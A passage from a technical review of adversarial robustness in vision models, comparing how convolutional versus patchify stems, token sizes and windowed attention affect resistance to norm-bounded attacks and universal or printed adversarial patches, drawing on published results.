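Easier training may partly explain why the convolutional stem helped ViT. Xiao and colleagues proposed convolutional stems because ViT is sensitive to the optimiser, its settings and the length of training, and they suspected that the patchify stem was the cause. Under the full adversarial recipe, the new stem also raised ViT-S's clean accuracy from 69.2% to 72.5%, which suggests that the network learned better overall. ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, so better training is a less convincing explanation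 for its ℓ2 gain.

The benefit also depends on the training recipe and the size of the network. When ConvNeXt-T started from a well-trained ordinary network but was trained for 50 passes with only light augmentation, both stems scored 42.4% against the ℓ2 attack. On ViT-B, with heavy augmentation and 50 passes, the convolutional stem raised the ℓ2 score by only 2.2 points and lowered the ℓ1 score by 1.9. The effect was also small on InternImage, a more recent network that already has a convolutional stem. Replacing that stem with a patchify stem left the ℓ∞ score at 47.0% and lowered the ℓ2 score by 1.3 points and the ℓ1 score by 1.4.

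### Which property of the stem matters

Singh and colleagues also compared several stems on ConvNeXt-T. The table lists robust accuracy in percent. "Region" means the width of the square of pixels that each output depends on.

| Stem | Region (pixels) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, stride 4 (patchify) | 4 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| 7×7, stride 4 | 7 | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 7×7, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 11 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
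| 5×5, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 9 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 7 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Overlap alone has little effect in these experiments. A single 7×7 layer at stride 4 and a pair of 3×3 layers at stride 2 have the same 7-pixel region and output spacing, but the single layer's ℓ2 score is 38.4% and the pair's is 47.8%. The gain could come from the pair's smaller filters or from the extra normalisation and GELU between its layers.

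Part of the pattern may also come from initialization, because the new stems in this comparison started from random weights while the rest of the network started from pretrained ones. When Singh and colleagues first trained the last two versions to similar clean accuracy and then repeated adversarial training, the differences between them almost disappeared.

Small filters are not always best, either. On ViT-S, a stem of two 7×7 layers at stride 4 scored 46.2% against the ℓ2 attack, and one of four 3×3 layers at stride 2 scored 46.3%. Both stems compute each token from a region 31 pixels wide. The larger filters did better against the ℓ1 attack (32.3% vs. 27.0%) but worse against the ℓ∞ attack (40.3% vs. 43.3%). In *First line of defense* (2024), widening the first layer's filters to 15×15 improved accuracy at every strength of norm-bounded attack tested.

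Peng and colleagues varied overlap more directly, on a ResNet-50 with ReLU. They used the same fast form of adversarial training for every version and tested on ImageNet's full validation set, but only against ℓ∞ attacks. "Postponed downsampling" keeps ResNet's 7×7 convolution but removes the pooling step and halves the grid in the next block instead.

| Stem | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, limit 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
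| ResNet-50's original | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| 4×4, stride 4 (patchify) | 55.40 | 31.68 |
| 2×2, stride 2 (patchify) | 56.38 | 31.91 |
| 4×4, stride 3 | 55.75 | 32.41 |
| 4×4, stride 2 | 56.58 | 32.83 |
| 4×4, stride 1 | 56.72 | 33.20 |
| Postponed downsampling | 57.08 | 33.08 |

Robust accuracy rises by 1.5 points as the stride of the 4×4 filter falls from 4 to 1. A smaller stride increases the overlap but also makes the stem's output finer, so the gain may not come from overlap alone. At stride 2, the 4×4 filter, whose adjacent positions overlap by 2 pixels, scores 0.9 points higher than the 2×2 filter, whose positions don't overlap. This comparison comes closer to isolating overlap, although the 4×4 filter also has more weights.

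These gains are small but probably not noise. Peng and colleagues trained the original ResNet-50 three times and evaluated each copy three times, and the nine scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. They did not report a standard deviation for each stem in the table. Widening the original stem from 64 channels to 96 added 1.5 points, as much as the whole change in stride, so overlap is not an especially effective way to improve a stem.

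### Does a patchify stem help or hurt?

Croce and Hein found that a patchify stem helps, while Singh et al. and Peng et al. recommend a convolutional one. Differences in which stem each experiment replaced explain most of the disagreement. The last two columns of the table give the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Old stem | New stem | Activation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
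| Croce and Hein | ResNet's original | 4×4 patchify | ReLU | −0.7 | +18.7 |
| Croce and Hein | ResNet's original | 4×4 patchify | GELU | +3.8 | +24.0 |
| Peng and colleagues | ResNet's original | 4×4 patchify | ReLU | +1.1 | Not tested |
| Peng and colleagues | 4×4 patchify | 4×4, stride 1 | ReLU | +1.5 | Not tested |
| Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T, full recipe | 4×4 patchify | Two 3×3 convolutions | GELU | +0.9 | +10.4 |
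| Singh and colleagues, ViT-S, full recipe | 16×16 patchify | Four 3×3 convolutions | GELU | +4.1 | +12.9 |

ResNet's original stem is convolutional, but it has one large filter followed by pooling. The convolutional stems that outperform patchify stems have several small filters or remove the pooling. A patchify stem can therefore be better than ResNet's original stem but worse than these other convolutional stems. No experiment compares all three kinds of stem with an ℓ2 test, so this ordering comes from combining results from different networks.

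With ReLU, the two results for ℓ∞ attacks (−0.7 and +1.1 points) differ by an amount within the random error of the 1,000-image test. The activation matters more, since the patchify stem's effect in the same set of experiments rises to +3.8 points with GELU.

Changing the training recipe can affect the results more than any change of stem. When Singh and colleagues moved from the basic recipe to the full one, leaving the patchify stem unchanged, ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose from 37.1% to 48.6%. A poorly suited recipe can even reverse the ranking of architectures. ConvNeXt-T beat ResNet-50 by almost 10 points in the experiments by Croce and Hein, but under the fast training of Peng and colleagues it reached only 21.4% clean accuracy and 10.5% robust accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 56.1% and 30.4%. Peng and colleagues attribute such failures to architectures needing different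 optimisers, learning rates and augmentation.

### From norm-bounded attacks to patches

No published study appears to have trained the same network with a patchify stem and with a convolutional stem, using one recipe, and attacked both versions with patches. The closest test is the modified ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 4-pixel squares rather than a ViT with 16-pixel tokens. The evidence is weaker still for ordinary training, because LeViT, the hybrid that Gu and colleagues tested, differs from ViT in more than its stem.

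Recent work hasn't filled the gap:

- **Patch attacks without a change of stem.** The four ViT-B models in *Vision Transformers* all have 16-pixel patchify stems. Two of them, DINO and its successor DINOv3, learned without labels, and their attack success rates were 99.97% and 65.17%. Kumar and Agarwal tested ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny with patches and added noise, but both models have patchify stems.
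- **Many architectures without patch attacks.** *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six datasets with adversarial training and found that a ConvNeXt did best overall, followed by hybrids of convolution and attention. The tests covered ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and natural corruptions.
- **Unequal recipes.** *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses adversarially trained versions of ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. The ResNet had a shorter training schedule and a different optimiser from the other three, so a gap between them wouldn't isolate the architecture.

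*A Guide to Robust Generalization* offers some support for using results on one attack to predict results on another. Across its 80 combinations of network and training loss, the average rank correlation between scores on different types of disturbance was about 0.8. But the combinations vary widely in overall quality, which raises or lowers all their scores together, so the high correlation doesn't mean that changing one component will have the same effect on robustness to every attack, as the modified ResNet-50 shows.

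A result for one network's stem also may not hold for another's, because their geometry differs. ConvNeXt-T's convolutional stem has regions 7 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart, so a 16×16 patch fully covers between four and nine of them. ViT's convolutional stem has 31-pixel regions, so the same patch can't fully cover any. If a convolutional stem protects against patches by keeping the attacker from fully controlling a token, it should help ViT far more than ConvNeXt. The ℓ2 results don't show such a difference, since the stem improved both networks by similar amounts under the full recipe.

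Testing this may require little new training, since Singh and colleagues released their code and robust models. An experimenter could run Croce and Hein's patch search on ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, each with both stems. With 5,000 images and robust accuracy near 20%, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 0.8 percentage points, small enough to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points. The search should include positions centred on the convolutional stem's regions, since an attack restricted to ViT's token grid could make the convolutional stem look safer than it is.

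## Universal and printed patches

Most of the patches in the experiments on alignment, token size and windows were made for a single image. An attacker with a printed sticker needs a universal patch, because the camera will capture the sticker against many backgrounds and at many positions.

Patches made for a single image are poor substitutes for universal patches because they usually fail on other images. When Gu and colleagues moved 16-pixel patches to other images, the patches fooled DeiT-small on 2.1% of them and DeiT-tiny on 6.4%. Even patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image, fooled DeiT-small on only 13.4% and ResNet-50 on 8.1%.

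Gu and colleagues could see parts of the target object in patches optimised over a set of images and all positions, for both DeiT and ResNet, although they could recognise nothing in their single-image patches. A universal patch may work partly as an exaggerated picture of the target class, which would make it depend less on the exact weights a model applies at one position.

### Random placement on ViT and Swin

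Shao trained a small convolutional network to generate universal patches for three transformers. Training placed each patch at a random position on the image and adjusted the generator to raise the transformer's score for a chosen wrong class, while the transformer's weights stayed fixed. Of the images each model classified correctly without a patch, the table gives the percentage it assigned to the chosen class once the patch was added.

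| Patch (pixels) | Share of image | Whole 16-pixel tokens at the worst offset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 4 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 9 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80×80 | 12.8% | 16 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

A large patch doesn't need to be aligned with the token grid to fool a ViT. All three patch sizes are above the 31-pixel threshold, so the attacker always controls several whole tokens.

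But the 48-pixel patch made ViT-B/16 predict the target class on only 6.7% of images, even though it covered at least four whole tokens. Gu and colleagues made DeiT-small predict a chosen class on 24.9% of images with patches that each covered one aligned token and were made for a single image. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that requiring a patch to work on many images and at many positions lowers its success rate more than the extra tokens raise it.

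Shao didn't test the same patches at aligned positions, so the results don't show how much alignment would add. Shao also didn't compare the generator with ordinary optimisation over random positions, which might work just as well.

A model can also make many errors that a targeted attack's success rate doesn't count. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) tested a different set of universal patches. MobileNet, a small convolutional network, predicted the target class on only 1.7% of images, but its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 54.1%. ViT-B/16 may likewise have misclassified far more than 6.7% of Shao's images, in which case its lead over Swin-B would be smaller on an untargeted measure.

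### Why Swin falls behind

Swin was among the most robust models against attacks on a single 16-pixel block, but it was by far the easiest to fool in Shao's test. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

**Patch area.** Swin's first-stage windows are 28 pixels wide. A 48-pixel patch fully covers at least one window in about half of all positions, and a 64-pixel patch always does. The covered window then has no tokens from the original image to dilute the attacker's. In the third stage, a 48-pixel patch can fill 9 of the 49 tokens in a window, or 18%, compared with 4.6% of all tokens under ViT's global attention.

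Area alone doesn't reverse the ranking, however. Swin-Base still did better than ViT when Joshi and colleagues attacked ten 16-pixel blocks, or 5.1% of the image. Those blocks were scattered, made for a single image and designed to cause any error rather than a specific one. At least one of these properties, or a difference in the models' weights, must also contribute to the reversal.

A universal patch for ViT has to work at all 256 offsets from the token grid. Swin's first layer has 4-pixel tokens, so there are only 16 offsets, which may make it easier to find one pattern that works at all of them. Swin's later stages merge tokens into larger squares, so the attacker's advantage could disappear deeper in the network. The idea that fewer offsets make the attack easier can't be tested with Shao's results, because every patch was placed at random. If it is right, ViT's lead at 48 pixels should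 shrink when the attacker knows the position in advance.

Fairly small patches made for individual images can also fool Swin-B. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) made such patches hard for people to notice, and placed each one where the model was vulnerable and the change would be hard to see. Patches covering 2% of the image, or about 32×32 pixels, made Swin-B predict the attacker's chosen class on 72.2% of images. Dutta and Zhang tested no ViT, so their result doesn't show whether Swin's rank also reverses for single-image patches.

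Shao suggests that Swin is more vulnerable because it emphasises low-level features, and notes that adversarial patches made for Swin look very different from those made for ViT. This explanation is plausible, since models with smaller tokens tend to rely more on texture, but the experiments don't establish it. Shifting a patch's colours changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on both ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. This suggests that the pattern matters more than the exact colours, but it doesn't show that Swin depends more on texture than ViT does.

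Limiting the patch's brightness reduced its success less on Swin-B than on ViT-B/16. Any patch that was stronger than it needed to be would be less affected by the limit, so this result does not show what made the patch strong.

**Different checkpoints.** For each architecture, Shao tested one set of released weights from a public library. Training alone can produce a gap as large as the one between Swin-B and ViT-B/16. In *Vision Transformers*, researchers fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to tell people from other objects and made a separate patch for each. Success rates on those models span 60 points, more than Shao's 53-point gap at 48 pixels.

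The fine-tuning in that study left the token layer and the first eight of the twelve transformer layers unchanged, so most of the difference probably comes from pretraining. The most and least vulnerable models received almost the same number of optimisation steps (3,039 and 3,024), so the length of the attack doesn't explain the difference. The patches were much larger than Shao's, though, covering 30% to 60% of the image.

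*Seeing Isn't Believing* later found the opposite order, with ViT more vulnerable than Swin. Its 64-pixel patches, placed at random positions, succeeded on 87.9% of images on ViT-B/16 and 19.6% on Swin-B, while Shao's results were 69.6% for ViT and 96.8% for Swin. The later figures should be treated with caution because another table in the paper gives 97.9% for what appears to be the same ViT-B/16 test, and two different ViTs have identical scores at 32 pixels, to two decimal places. The conflict is a reason not to treat Shao's ranking as settled, but it isn't good evidence that Swin is safer.

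These data rule out area as the whole explanation, but they can't separate the effects of the other three factors. An experimenter could separate them by attacking the same ViT and Swin weights with 48-pixel patches and varying, one at a time, whether the patch must work on one image or many, whether its position is known or random, and whether it must cause a chosen wrong answer or any wrong answer. Repeating the test on several checkpoints of each architecture would show how much the results depend on training.

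### Large patches hide differences between architectures

Shao tested no convolutional network, so the 99.6% success rate on Swin-B has no baseline. Dutta and Zhang provide one at a similar size. They ran five attacks with 84×84-pixel patches, which cover 14% of the image, and tried to make each model output "toaster". The table gives success rates in percent on 1,000 images.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin-T | Swin-B |
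|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch, the original universal method | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| LaVAN, a visible patch | 100.0 | 93.6 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| GDPA, a patch blended into the image | 93.7 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 85.1 |
| MPGD, small changes inside the patch | 97.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 70.5 |
| IAP, the hard-to-see patch | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

The Google Patch succeeds almost every time on all four networks, including the two convolutional ones. Swin-B's near-total failure against an 80-pixel patch is therefore normal for a patch of that size and isn't evidence of a weakness in windowed attention.

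Differences reappear when the attack is more restricted. MPGD, which could change each colour value by at most 16/255, succeeded on 98.8% of images against Swin-T but only 70.5% against Swin-B. The two models have the same token and window sizes, so the 28-point gap must come from something else, such as model size or training.

Gu and colleagues found a similar ceiling when they limited patches to changes too small to notice. With a patch 32 pixels wide, the fooling rate was 38.7% on DeiT-small and 20.9% on ResNet-50. At 112 pixels, the rates were 100% and 98.3%. Comparing architectures requires patches small or constrained enough to fail on a fair share of images.

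### Patches made on one network and used on another

An attacker without access to the target model can make a patch on other networks and hope that it transfers. Pintor and colleagues built ImageNet-Patch to test this transfer quickly. It contains ten 50×50-pixel patches, each aimed at one class, such as "banana" or "cellular phone". They optimised the patches jointly on three convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, while rotating them by up to 22.5 degrees and moving them up to 68 pixels from the centre.

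They then applied the patches to 5,000 images and tested 127 networks, but grouped the results by training type rather than architecture. The 15 models in their detailed table include no transformers. They call the evaluation approximate and say that attacking the target model directly is more accurate.

These are the patches that barely affected ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny in Kumar and Agarwal's tests. To make their ten networks comparable, the table below gives each network's drop in accuracy as a share of its clean accuracy. The last two columns give the share of images assigned to the patch's target class, without and with added shot noise, a kind of random graininess.

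| Network | Used to make the patches | Accuracy lost (%) | Target class (%) | Target class, with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 87 | 26.3 | 36.9 |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 84 | 58.0 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 61 | 46.1 | 77.5 |
| Xception | No | 48 | 8.3 | 16.8 |
| VGG-16 | No | 41 | 11.7 | 39.6 |
| GoogLeNet | No | 38 | 10.9 | 30.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | No | 34 | 4.5 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 26 | 7.0 | 28.5 |
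| ViT-B/16 | No | 3 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Swin-Tiny | No | 2 | 0.7 | 10.8 |

The patches work best on the three networks they were made for, less well on other convolutional networks and hardly at all on the transformers. Similarity to the source networks could explain this order. Shao's results count against another possible explanation, that transformers are inherently more robust to universal patches. A 48-pixel patch made for Swin-B reached its target on 59.5% of images, whereas these slightly larger patches did so on 0.7% with Swin-Tiny. The difference in size between the two Swin models is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

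Testing patches made on ViT or Swin against ResNet-50 would settle whether transformers are inherently safer. If they are, those patches should fool ResNet-50 easily. The closest existing test, by Gu and colleagues, used single-image patches of 16 pixels, which almost never transferred in either direction.

Training data may explain part of the transformers' advantage. Pintor and colleagues tested two networks from 2019, before the first Vision Transformer, that were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. These networks lost only 8% and 11% of their accuracy. A third network trained on extra data lost 31%, so more data doesn't guarantee resistance.

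The transformers also look less secure in the noise results. Kumar and Agarwal didn't report accuracy under noise alone, so the further fall in accuracy could come from the noise rather than the patch. The target-class scores are more informative because random noise should not favour the attacker's chosen class. Shot noise raised the target-class score from 0.7% to 10.8% on Swin-Tiny and from 0.7% to 5.0% on ViT-B/16. The patches were therefore influencing both models even when they rarely changed the prediction.

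A patch can raise the target class's score without making it the top prediction. On GoogLeNet, Pintor and colleagues found that the target class ranked first on 9% of images but in the top five on 33%. Measuring the top-five rate on transformers would show how close these patches come to working there.

*Vision Transformers* adapts a technique for attacking convolutional person detectors by replacing its loss with one for classification and optimising a new patch on each ViT. The paper describes its high success rates as transfer from convolutional networks to ViTs, but only the method was transferred, so the results don't show that a patch made on a convolutional network will fool a ViT. The paper includes one example of a finished patch transferring between models, both of them ViTs. The patch lowered the probability of "person" from 99.4% to 30.3% on a single image.

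### Printed patches

Exact alignment hardly matters for printed patches. If the camera tilts by a few degrees, the patch's edges are no longer parallel to the token borders, so no position can align them. Distance probably matters more, because doubling it roughly halves the patch's width in the photograph. A patch 80 pixels wide would shrink to about 40, smaller than the 48-pixel patches that rarely reached their target on ViT-B/16 in Shao's digital test.

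Shao printed patches on A4 paper with a laser printer, put them beside objects and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors. Some photographs show the patch at an angle or on bent paper, and ViT-B/16 still predicted the target class. These examples show that a printed patch can fool a ViT without being aligned to its token grid. Shao calls the patches robust but reports no success rate, and didn't run this test on Swin-B.

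Dutta and Zhang reported that their printed patches had an average success rate of 70% on five kinds of object, with five photographs of each. They counted any wrong answer as a success and optimised each patch over four possible positions. With 25 independent photographs, the standard error would be about nine percentage points, but photographs of the same object probably aren't independent, so the real error is probably larger. They did not report separate results for convolutional networks and transformers. APRICOT, an earlier collection that Pintor and colleagues describe, is larger, with 1,000 photographs of printed patches, but those patches target object detectors.

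Neither test can show whether token size, the stem or windowed attention affects a printed patch. Larger sets of photographs would help, but lighting and viewpoint vary between photographs. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes a more controlled method that digitally reconstructs a real scene and keeps one patch fixed while the viewing conditions change. Running a ViT, a Swin and a ResNet on the same views, each with a patch made for that model, would allow a direct comparison at known distances and angles.
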